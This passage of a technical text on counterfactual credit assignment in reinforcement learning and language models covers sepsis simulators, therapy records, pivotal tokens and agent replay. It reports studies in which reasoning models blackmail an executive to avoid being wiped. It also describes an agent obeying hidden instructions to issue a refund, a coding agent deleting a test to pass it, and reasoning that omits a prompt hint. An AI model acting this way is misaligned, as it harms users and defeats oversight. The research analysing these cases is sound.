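The property is still an assumption about the world. It is plausible when good luck helps both actions, as clear roads help a taxi on any route. In the third version of the die game, bad luck for one action is usually good luck for the other. Gumbel-max therefore gives the wrong answer, and data on outcomes would never reveal the mistake.

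Replaying a simulator with the same random numbers avoids the assumption if the question is about the simulation itself, because the code is the mechanism. For questions about the real world, the replay is reliable only to the extent that the code matches the real source of luck. As the example with four outcomes shows, two programs can have identical probabilities and still give different answers.

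When nobody knows the mechanism, a range is more honest than a single number. If A lost, the probability that B would have won lies between these limits:

max(0, p_B − p_A)/(1 − p_A) and min(p_B, 1 − p_A)/(1 − p_A)

In the die game, this range runs from 0 to 1, so the data don't narrow it. If B lost, A's chance of winning lies between 0.2 and 1. The range is narrower when the actions differ more. If A won 90% of the time instead of 60%, its chance of winning when B lost would lie between 0.8 and 1.

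### Patients who might have lived

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 simulated patients treated by a good policy with access to all the relevant information. They hid two variables, glucose level and diabetes, learned a model from the records and trained a new policy on that model. The new policy performed worse than the old one, but two standard estimates based on the records showed it performing better.

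The counterfactual estimate was just as optimistic on average, but it also showed which patients accounted for the supposed improvement. In 10% of the records, the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag looked at one of these patients and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, and it had learned that patients usually go home when their other vital signs are normal and treatment stops.

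The counterfactual for this patient was wrong but useful, because it pointed to a specific record that a doctor could check. A claim that a policy is better on average gives a doctor much less to check.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the same construction to search for better decisions. Given a recorded episode, they look for the best outcome that someone could have reached by changing at most a few actions. Let h(s,r,c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. At each step, one can keep the recorded action a* or use up a change:

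h(s,r,c) = max{ R(s,a*) + E[h(s′,r−1,c)], max_{a≠a*} (R(s,a) + E[h(s′,r−1,c−1)]) }

The expectations use transition probabilities that take account of what happened in that episode. Working backwards from the last step gives the best policy for choosing the changes.

They applied this to records of 73 people who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. Each person attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The therapist chose a theme for each session, and the patient filled in a questionnaire about the severity of their symptoms. Allowing three changes of theme made little difference for most patients, but it improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for one in five.

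For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The method most often changed the sessions at steps 10, 13 and 16. At step 10, the patient had begun to get worse again. The method replaced work on negative thoughts with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up rewarding activities. A clinical psychology researcher said this was sensible, because patients with severe symptoms find it very hard to work on their thoughts.

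That is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one case. The model estimated what follows each of 55 combinations of severity and theme from at most 1,460 sessions, so the search may select themes that did well by luck. Therapists may also have chosen themes for reasons missing from the records. Apart from the few changes, the method keeps every later theme as recorded, although a real therapist would respond to a patient's recovery. It therefore replaces the continuation policy with a fixed list of actions.

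Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends on the choice of causal model, and suggest trying others.

### Dividing an effect between people and events

An alternative action often changes what everyone does afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of those changes from the action's effect on the surroundings. In the paper's example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated sepsis patient, a clinician can override them, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of using a ventilator, the treatment would have had an estimated 0.82 probability of success.

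The method compares three scenarios:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later treatment decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | 0 |
| As recorded | As they would have been after the alternative | 0.374 |
| Alternative | As they would have been after the alternative | 0.82 |

The change in later decisions accounts for 0.374, or 45.6% of the effect. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, comes from the treatment's influence on the patient's condition.

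The order of the changes matters, as it does when a value is not a simple sum. One could instead change the treatment first and measure its effect with all the later decisions kept as recorded. In a separate grid-world experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that adding this effect to the effect of the later decisions did not give the total effect. Their formula always adds up to the total because it changes the later decisions first and the original action second.

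Shapley values then divide the first part between the clinician and the AI. The AI's later recommendations account for 26.5% of the total effect, and the clinician's own later decisions account for 19.1%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted how the AI would respond might therefore carry 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

They tested the division on 8,728 alternative actions, each of which would have raised a failed treatment's chance of success by at least 0.8. The clinician's share shrank as the clinician's trust in the AI grew, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation.

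An agent can have influence even when its share is zero. In the grid world, a language model tells two robots what to fetch and where to take it. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up a different object, the language model told it to deliver that object somewhere else. The robot received all the credit for the later decisions and the language model received none, because only the robots act on the grid directly. Anyone using these shares to assign responsibility would overlook the language model's role.

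The method divides the effect on the patient's condition among later time steps, according to how much of the uncertainty about that effect comes from chance at each step. In the sepsis example, it assigns nearly all of the effect to step 13. The largest share marks the step where chance mattered most. The treatment may have changed the patient's condition more at a step with a smaller share, because a change that was certain to happen adds no uncertainty and so gets no share.

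All of these figures also depend on noise monotonicity, the assumption that the possible results of each step have an order in which a higher random number never gives a lower result. A different order can change the answer, as it did in the example with four outcomes.

### Separating skill from luck

The simplest way to separate skill from luck doesn't need a structural causal model. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) describes two people who each pick numbers for a lottery. Only one wins, but both choices had the same expected reward, so the win was luck. The paper uses the advantage to measure the part of a return that the agent caused. For a single decision, whatever remains is luck:

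return = V(s) + A(s,a) + luck

For the taxi that heads for the passenger 80% of the time, the state value is 10.78 and the advantage of heading for the passenger is 0.28. If the taxi runs dry, its return is −18.10, of which luck accounts for −29.16. If it delivers, its return is 14.30, of which luck accounts for +3.24. Over many runs, the luck averages zero. The decision gets the same credit of 0.28 whether or not the taxi runs dry, which is appropriate for judging the decision by what was known at the time.

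Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that the advantage misses how an action can allow later actions to affect the return. In their example, an agent acts at random, and its first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the right final action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. Both branches have an expected return of 0.5 for a random agent, so the first action always has an advantage of zero. Yet when the agent wins on the skill branch, its first action allowed the final one to affect the reward.

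Their method replaces some of the recorded actions with new ones from a baseline policy, measures how much the return falls and divides the total fall with Shapley values. Take a winning run on the skill branch, with only two actions and a random baseline:

| Actions replaced | Average return | Fall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

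The first action receives ½(0.25) + ½(0.5 − 0.5) = 0.125, and the last receives ½(0.5) + ½(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.375. These sum to 0.5, which is how much better the run went than a random agent's average.

The method also needs a rule for choosing random outcomes. Li and colleagues keep the recorded outcome as long as the state and the action match the original run, and draw a new one as soon as either differs. This is the second version of the die game, with a separate die for each action. They correctly point out that any decision process can be represented this way, but the same is true of Gumbel-max.

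In a single run, the rule can credit or blame an action for pure luck. Suppose the coin on the luck branch is tossed after the last action and comes up 1. Replacing that action with a different one triggers a new toss, which averages 0.5, so the last action receives a credit of about 0.19 although it had no influence on the coin. When the coin comes up 0, the action receives the same amount of blame. The credit and blame cancel on average, which is enough for training but not for explaining a single run. Gumbel-max would keep the original result of the toss, because both actions give the coin the same probabilities.

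Li and colleagues used the credits to train agents. On a 100-step version of the skill and luck problem, several older methods did as well or better when the rewards had no added noise. With moderate noise, the new method beat all of them. It also did best on a chain of up to 25 steps where every action must be right and each step offers a tempting smaller reward. On that task it needed fewer episodes than the other methods, but not less simulation in total, because it simulated 16 alternative runs for every real one.

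Their last experiment explains a successful run instead of training an agent. The agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When its actions are compared with those of a random policy, nearly all of them receive similar credit, because one wrong move is enough to spoil the run. When they are compared with those of a policy that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, picking up the key and opening the door still receive credit, but the steps after the door receive almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

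## Applying the comparison to language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token changes what the model is likely to write next, so a response is a long series of decisions. The comparison of expected returns carries over almost unchanged:

| Term | Taxi | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, fuel and passenger | The prompt and everything written so far |
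| Action | A move | A token, a sentence of reasoning or a call to a tool |
| Continuation policy | The trained driving policy | The same model with the same sampling settings |
| Return | Discounted sum of fares and costs | Usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a grader's score |

With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the expected return is the chance of success. Adding a given piece of text to a given state always leads to the same new state, so the value of an action is the value of the text with that action appended. Tool calls can be an exception because a tool's reply may vary.

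Saving the state is also easier than in most games, because it only requires copying the text. *VinePPO* estimates the value of each step in a solution by feeding the partial text back to the model and sampling new endings. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to divide credit among a model's steps, warns that feeding the text back can differ from resuming the original computation. It recommends reporting a noise floor, meaning how much repeated runs of the same text differ.

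### One comparison and its cost

Suppose a model is solving an equation with fractions. It can multiply both sides by each denominator in turn, or it can cross-multiply. Comparing the two takes three steps:

1. Cut the text just before the choice.
2. Append one option and sample 100 completions, then do the same with the other option.
3. Grade every completion and subtract the success rates.

If 40 completions succeed after the first option and 85 after the second, the return difference is 0.45 in favour of cross-multiplying. Its standard error is:

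SE = √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.06

The 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.57, so 100 completions are plenty here, but far too few for measuring small differences. When both options succeed about half the time, measuring a difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.0125 takes 3,200 completions per option.

Testing every step takes much more computation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied solutions that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and sampled 100 completions per sentence, or about 14,400 per solution. If the completions average half the length of the solution, the model has to write about 30 million tokens to explain one solution. Testing every token instead would take nearly 900 million. These figures cover only the comparison with whatever the model would otherwise have written. Also testing a specific alternative at every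 step would double them.

### Pivotal tokens

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls tokens that sharply change the chance of success "pivotal tokens". Its main illustration is a maths problem that GPT-4o solves 31% of the time. The researchers sampled 529 completions after every token of one solution and marked each token that changed the success rate by at least 0.2. The word "negative" made success likely. Later, the model wrote "a" where it would usually have written "b", which put the solution at risk again.

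The large sample matters because a solution has so many tokens. With only 100 completions per token, the standard error of each change is about 0.07 when success is near 50%. In a solution of 4,208 tokens where no token had any effect, about 20 would pass the 0.2 threshold by chance.

To find pivotal tokens with less computation, the researchers split a solution into segments and compared the success rates at the two ends of each. They kept splitting any segment where the rates differed by more than a threshold, until they reached single tokens. They skipped problems that the model solved less than 20% or more than 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in those. The search can miss a rise and a fall in the success rate that cancel within one segment, as they do in the researchers' illustration.

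Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. The report describes a choice like that between the two ways of clearing fractions, where both are valid but the model finishes more reliably after cross-multiplying. An explanation that called the other method wrong would be false, because that method is only worse for this model.

The researchers then trained Phi-4 on pairs of better and worse tokens. Its score rose from 77.1 to 80.5 on competition maths problems and from 47.3 to 53.6 on graduate-level science questions, but fell from 66.2 to 63.0 on a test of following instructions. The pairs evidently carried useful information about maths and science, although the training also included a small amount of other data.

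*VinePPO* works with whole steps of a solution and found that most of them have little or no effect on the chance of success. By default, it samples only nine completions per step. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the success rate from 256 completions, and 70% to 90% of estimates were. But nine completions can only give multiples of one ninth, and the closest of these to 0.5 are 0.44 and 0.56, so an estimate for a step with a success rate of 0.5 always counts as wrong. The high accuracy must come from steps where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Nine completions are enough for training, which averages over many steps, but not for explaining one close decision.

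### Sentences of reasoning

A sentence is easier to interpret than a token, and it often corresponds to one step of reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues tested a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on ten maths problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For each sentence, they compared the final answers the model reached after keeping the sentence with those it reached after writing something else in its place.

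The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such samples don't help measure whether the sentence matters. The study therefore kept only replacements with a different meaning, as judged by a program that measures sentence similarity. Without this filter, a sentence the model almost always writes would seem unimportant, for the same reason that a habitual action has a small advantage.

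They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether adding a sentence raised or lowered the success rate. It is 0.53 if the sentence raises the rate from 0.40 to 0.85, and 0.43 if the sentence lowers it from 0.85 to 0.40. An explanation should therefore also give the success rates.

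Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations had smaller effects, probably because the plan had already determined which calculation the model would do. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. Its chance of success declines until sentence 13, where it decides to convert the number to decimal, and then rises steeply. It eventually gives the correct answer, 19.

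An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It ranks calculations highest and misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the conversion when it has to answer. In policy terms, forcing an answer replaces the continuation policy with one that stops thinking. The result is correct for that policy but doesn't describe how the model normally works.

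### Ideas that come back

When a driving policy returns to its original path after a forced action, the two futures rejoin. Similarly, if a sentence is removed from a language model's output, the model may generate the same idea again later. Suppose an idea raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.85, and the model generates it again in 80% of completions after someone removes it. The success rate without the sentence is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.76. Removing the sentence lowers the success rate by 0.09, while keeping the idea from ever appearing would lower it by 0.45. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting one has to specify which it is.

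Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistent an idea is and how much it affects the outcome. They resample the text wherever the idea reappears and count how many attempts it takes before the idea stops reappearing. Then they compare the original outcomes with those of completions that never mention the idea.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a test scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them altogether had almost no effect, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. They conclude that the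 statements about survival probably did not drive the decision, though they don't claim that this settles what goes on inside the models.

The result for plans needs some caution because part of the measured effect comes from the selection. Keeping only the completions that never mention a plan to blackmail also removes most completions that end in blackmail, whatever caused it. This objection applies less to the finding about self-preservation, because that effect stayed tiny even after the same kind of selection.

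### Text the model would not write

A game has a fixed list of moves, and any legal move is a fair alternative. With a language model, a user can propose any sentence, including one the model would never generate at that point. The text that follows may then ignore or contradict the sentence, and the comparison will show little effect.

Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested other options. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other models, or from the same model in another context, changed the blackmail rate very little. They also sampled many possible next sentences from the model itself and picked those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the sentence were absent after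 11% of the sentences sampled this way, compared with 25% to 28% of the others.

Someone who wants to test a user's suggestion should sample short continuations until one expresses it, then compare full completions from there. Sampling a single sentence hundreds of times takes little compute. If the suggestion never appears, the user should know, because inserting it by hand would make the comparison describe how the model continues from text it was unlikely to write.

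### Tool calls

Agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks, also search files, send emails and run code. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compare such actions in a simulated back office for an online shop. They restore a failed run to the moment before one tool call, replace the call, and let the same agent continue five times. The return difference between the replacement and the original is the success rate of these five continuations minus that of five continuations after the original call.

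In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. With a corrected email, it completed the task in all five continuations, compared with one of five after the original. Two of the models that Canale and Soulis asked to repair the run instead replaced a call nine steps earlier with an order lookup. The agent then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none after the original call. With so few continuations, the difference between three and none could easily be luck.

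Testing whether a different call would have rescued a failed run requires a control that replays the original call. When Canale and Soulis did this at a random step of a failed run, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a search for steps whose replacement turns failure into success. If someone tried one useless replacement at each of ten steps, and each attempt had an independent 27.7% chance of success, at least one replacement would appear to work in 96% of searches.

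Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ask instead where an agent lost its chance of success. They restarted a coding agent at many points in 47 failed attempts to fix real software problems and ran 15,576 continuations in total. In one case, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code. In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for most of the loss.

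Four language models also read the failed runs and marked what they judged to be the first mistake. For 66% of the marked steps, the measured success rate did not drop. This is strong evidence against relying on the transcript to find the decisive action, but the 66% probably includes some steps where the true rate fell slightly. Many of the measurements used only 16 continuations on each side. If the true rate fell from 0.3 to 0.2, samples of that size would show no drop about a third of the time.

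A drop in the success rate measures something different from a return difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions, decides to grant a refund and then issues it. The paper argues that blaming the call that issues the refund is a mistake, because the call only carries out the decision. Suppose the agent issues the refund 99% of the time once the decision is on record. The call then changes the probability of a refund by only 0.01, because the agent had already decided. Yet replacing the call with a refusal could prevent the refund, so the return difference is large and blocking the call would still have helped.

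Restoring an agent's surroundings is harder than copying text. Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed between replays. The state also includes the number of steps the agent has left, since a late restart may fail just because it runs out of steps. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the accuracy of the reconstruction as a question to settle before comparing actions.

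### Cheaper estimates

A learned model can replace some of the continuations. *TRACER* (2026) trains one to predict the later cost of an agent's decisions about how much of each tool's output to keep. When compared with real continuations from saved states, the predictions had the right sign 84% of the time and a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured costs. They are accurate enough for choosing which decisions to test with real continuations, but about one in six explanations based on them alone would get the direction wrong.

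DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues' word-masking method, takes even less compute because it samples no completions. It runs the model only twice, once with the chosen words masked and once without, then makes a single backward pass through the network to divide up the change in the response's log-probability.

Ordinary backpropagation would use the slope at the original input, which is inaccurate for large changes. For example, when x rises from 1 to 3, x² rises by 8, but the slope at 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4 and gives exactly 8. When two quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint effect equally. For the taxi whose value was trips times fare, this gives the same 30 and 20 as integrated gradients. The words' shares always add up to the measured change.

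Liang and colleagues tested the rankings by masking the highest-ranked words first and recording how quickly the response became less probable. On an eight-billion-parameter model, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. Several other methods did better when a question asked for eight separate facts. DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds for 16 examples, compared with 12.2 for its closest rival.

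These shares show which words in the prompt made a response more probable, not whether the response was good. A misleading sentence can receive a large positive share for supporting a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues connect their approach to return differences only through a short proof that the average of these differences is the advantage, and they report no experiment on this connection. Applying DeltaTrace to two candidate responses and subtracting the shares would show what made the model favour one over the other. Finding out which response leads to more success would still require generating completions.

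### When the score is not what the user wants

The score in a game is usually the agreed aim, but a language model's grader can reward something the user doesn't want. This is true whether the grader is a set of software tests, an answer key or another language model. Suppose a coding agent can repair a fault or delete the test that detects it. If the tests pass 40% of the time after the repair and 95% of the time after the deletion, deletion's expected return is 0.55 higher. The calculation is correct, but a reader who takes passing the tests to mean that the program works will wrongly conclude that deletion is the better fix.

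The explanation should name the grader and, where possible, report a second measure of the same completions, such as whether the program passes tests the agent can't change. Grading with an answer key has a milder version of the problem, because a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still gets full marks.

### Whether the difference explains the choice

GPT-4o gave the helpful word "negative" a probability of 0.31 and "product", its most likely word at that point, 0.66. Sampling happened to pick "negative". The rise in the success rate shows that the choice mattered, but it can't be the reason for the choice, because the model was more likely to pick "product".

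A difference in success rates is a plausible reason for the model's choice if the model tends to choose the method that succeeds more often. If it usually cross-multiplies on problems where that works better, and usually doesn't where it works worse, its choices depend on something related to success. Training on the same score makes this pattern more likely, because it raises the probability of tokens that lead to higher scores. Even then, the model may have learned a habit that works on average, without predicting the consequences in each case.

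Sentences that accompany a decision can also be mistaken for reasons for it. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. Responses containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but writing that sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Sentences describing an applicant as overqualified did make rejection more likely.

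Sometimes the cause of an answer is in the prompt and isn't mentioned in the reasoning. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 responses that gave this answer without mentioning the professor, removed the hint from the prompt, and had the model complete longer and longer portions of each response. The share of completions with the wrong answer usually rose gradually. A comparison at any one sentence would find only a small effect, and none of the sentences would mention the hint, so finding its influence requires changing the prompt.

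## Checking whether the explanation is true of the policy

When an explanation gives the taxi's direct trip a return 1.38 higher than refuelling, a reader may conclude that the direct trip is better, that the agent's critic rates it higher, and that the policy chose it for that reason. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the last two claims coincide. If a DQN's estimates are 11.2 for the passenger and 9.9 for the station, it heads for the passenger because 11.2 is larger. Lowering the first estimate below 9.9 or raising the second above 11.2 would change the action. The estimates could be wrong, though, so heading for the passenger could still be the worse choice.

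When a policy network is trained by gradients with a critic, the critic's estimates help determine which actions an update makes more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent. After training, the policy network runs alone, and deleting the critic would not change its actions. The critic's estimates can therefore explain a choice only through their past effect on training.

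Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a policy whose actions did not match its critic's values. They used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic gave its highest values to states where the agent was touching that wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the trained agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. An agent that followed the critic would have stopped at the wall or returned to it.

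### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues similarly distinguish predictions, which may come from the agent or an observer, from the agent's behaviour and its outcomes. In their driving example, road signs show both the direction and the distance to the destination. If the car uses only the direction, the distance affects neither its behaviour nor its return. But the distance helps predict the return, so a critic's estimate may depend heavily on it. Someone who divided that estimate among the inputs could wrongly conclude that the car steers by distance.

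Watching a car drive may not show whether an explanation of its policy is true. Beechey and colleagues describe two cars that both turn right at a sign with an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. One uses only the arrow, while the other turns right if it sees either the arrow or the distance. They behave identically until someone covers the arrow. The first car then turns at random, and the second still turns right.

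Many tests of explanations use changes like this. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers remove whatever is critical according to the explanation and measure how far the agent's performance falls. When the explanation compares two actions, recording whether the policy switches to the alternative is better, because at the junction, where both turns are equally good, the choice could change without any loss of performance.

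### When the critic is wrong about the alternative

A large estimated difference may be wrong if the alternative hardly appears in the training data. Rollouts can show whether the critic's differences have the right sign and size. This check should include the decision being explained, because the taxi's event predictions were accurate on average but badly wrong in a few cases.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, ran a related test on critics that help train language models. They cut responses at fixed points and sampled completions from each point to measure the chance of success. Between neighbouring points, the critic's value and the measured chance moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than a coin toss. When the model wrongly claimed in one solution that x = 0 was the only answer, its chance of success fell by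 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the critic to keep a running total of the log-odds of success, which each new token raises or lowers. This raised the average maths scores of two models by 7.0 and 8.4 points. A separate comparison held the policy fixed and counted only changes that were large relative to sampling noise. The new critic got the direction of change right 53.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. The redesign evidently helps training, but the critic is still far too unreliable to explain a single step.

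The test covers successive points in one response, not two actions in one state. However, *VinePPO* compared alternative next steps, and the critics it tested also did little better than chance. Their errors grew towards the end of a solution, possibly because later steps look less like the training data. A check limited to early decisions would therefore overstate a critic's accuracy.

A policy can learn well from a critic that makes mistakes. In the simplest version of PPO for language models, each token's score is the final reward minus the critic's value for the text before that token. If that value is wrong, the error shifts the scores of all possible next tokens equally, so on average it doesn't change which tokens training favours. A mistake in the critic is therefore weak evidence that the policy makes the same mistake.

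The rollouts also have to use the continuation policy that the critic assumes. In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, Dimitrov and Spigler (2026) studied drug doses for a simulated tumour. A network trained to imitate a hand-designed schedule cured all 30 test cases, but none after further training with soft actor-critic. In 96% of the states reached by following the successful schedule, the new critic gave the failed policy's dose a higher value than the curative one, by 1.26 on average.

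Dimitrov and Spigler treat this as a ranking error, and it may be one. But the critic's value for the curative dose assumes that the failed policy chooses every later dose. One good dose followed by months of bad ones may not cure the patient, so the ranking could be correct under that assumption. Two sets of rollouts would show whether it is, one in which the failed policy continues after each dose and one in which the successful schedule does. If the curative dose does better even when the failed policy continues, the critic is wrong. If it does better only with the successful schedule, the critic may be accurate about a bad policy, like that of the taxi that turns round whenever someone forces it into the back streets.

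The software in this study trains its critic on doses rescaled to a range of −1 to 1, while the simulator uses 0 to 1. Anyone who passed the simulator's doses to the critic without rescaling them would get values for the wrong doses.

### When the policy ignores the value

Even if rollouts confirm that an action is better, the policy may have chosen it for some other reason. Rachum and colleagues measure a policy's preference between two actions without using values at all:

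preference = π(a₁|s) − π(a₂|s)

The simplest test counts how often this preference has the same sign as the measured return difference, leaving out states where the interval for that difference includes zero. If the signs match in 90 of 100 states, the agreement rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%.

For two equally common actions, an agreement rate near 50% suggests that the policy ignores the value. A high rate is harder to interpret. If heading for the passenger is the better action in 92% of states, a taxi that always does so will score 92% while ignoring its fuel. The agreement rate should therefore be compared with that of the best fixed habit.

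A stronger test is to change the state until the return difference reverses. In the first town, the direct trip has the higher expected return only while the chance of running out of fuel is below about 14%. A tester can gradually lower the fuel level and note the level at which refuelling has the higher expected return and the level at which the policy starts to refuel. If the two levels are close, the policy's choice depends on something closely related to the return. If the policy never switches, the return difference is not its reason for heading to the passenger.

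The altered states should be ones the taxi could plausibly meet, because a network may behave strangely in other states. Even a close match doesn't prove that the network calculates returns. It may have learned to refuel when its fuel drops below a certain level, which would produce the same switch.

### When the total is right but the parts are wrong

Suppose a critic has a separate output for each reward type, and for the decision in the first town it gives +1.54 for time, −0.16 for the fare and 0 for running dry. The total, 1.38, is correct, but the parts are those for the second town, where the taxi has a full tank. In the first town, the fare should contribute +1.46 and the risk of running dry −1.62.

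Checking the total can't reveal this error. The test is to run the actual policy after each action, record each reward type separately and compare its average with the critic's output. HRA's parts fail this test because each one assumes a different policy. Warning signs include impossible values, such as the positive estimates for penalties in Lunar Lander, and a zero for an event that occurs in rollouts. Thirty runs are usually enough to catch a missing one-in-ten risk, such as an empty tank on the direct trip, since all 30 would avoid it only 4% of the time.

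A mismatch can still be useful to someone debugging the agent, as the blackjack agent's inaccurate belief map was.

### When the policy learned a different goal

An explanation based on reward assumes that the policy pursues that reward. In CoinRun, the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, moving right led to the coin, so a comparison of returns would have justified almost every step to the right. But when Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic's values did not reveal the problem, because they were about the same on average whether or not the coin was visible.

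In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Observing the agent in training may not reveal the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge whether code is correct. The agent could learn to predict the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, an agent with either goal gets a perfect score on them.

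*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if a policy can be optimal for the wrong goal and do badly at the intended one. If such levels make up a share α of training and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most α in average return, so training only weakly penalizes the wrong goal when α is small. In three maze games, standard training produced policies with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two games and 1% in the third.

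Varying the coin's position during training had also helped in earlier experiments. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

Testing is also harder when the states that distinguish two goals are rare. If 1% of states do so, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A better test is to name a plausible rival goal, construct states where it and the reward favour different actions, and count how often the policy follows each. This can rule out only the rivals that someone thinks of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead search for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the policy's expected return and the best achievable one. This doesn't require naming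 a rival, but it does require a good estimate of the best return. In their most complex game, poor estimates made one version of the method do worse than standard training.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what agents pursue when their possible goals conflict. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape, either with one goal throughout or with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs. For 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, giving each object a single score correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

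Agents trained on a second goal also kept some of their attraction to the first, so a return difference calculated with only the latest reward may omit part of what the policy pursues. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Results from one agent are therefore a poor guide to what another has learned.

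### Tracing a preference to bad experiences

For an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value, one can also trace the values back to events in training, as *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does. The agent drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, and chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. It keeps its values in a table, and the researchers log every update. They call an update a bad experience if it involves a safety or task event, such as leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane.

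They can replay this log exactly, starting from the same table and using the same order and step sizes. They compare three versions:

- FULL keeps every update and reproduces the trained agent.
- SKIP omits the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps the bad experiences but removes their penalties.

The agent trained in six stages, each starting from the previous stage's table, and the replays change only the current stage. The final task was a 232-metre loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The table shows how many of 40 test runs reached the goal:

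| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
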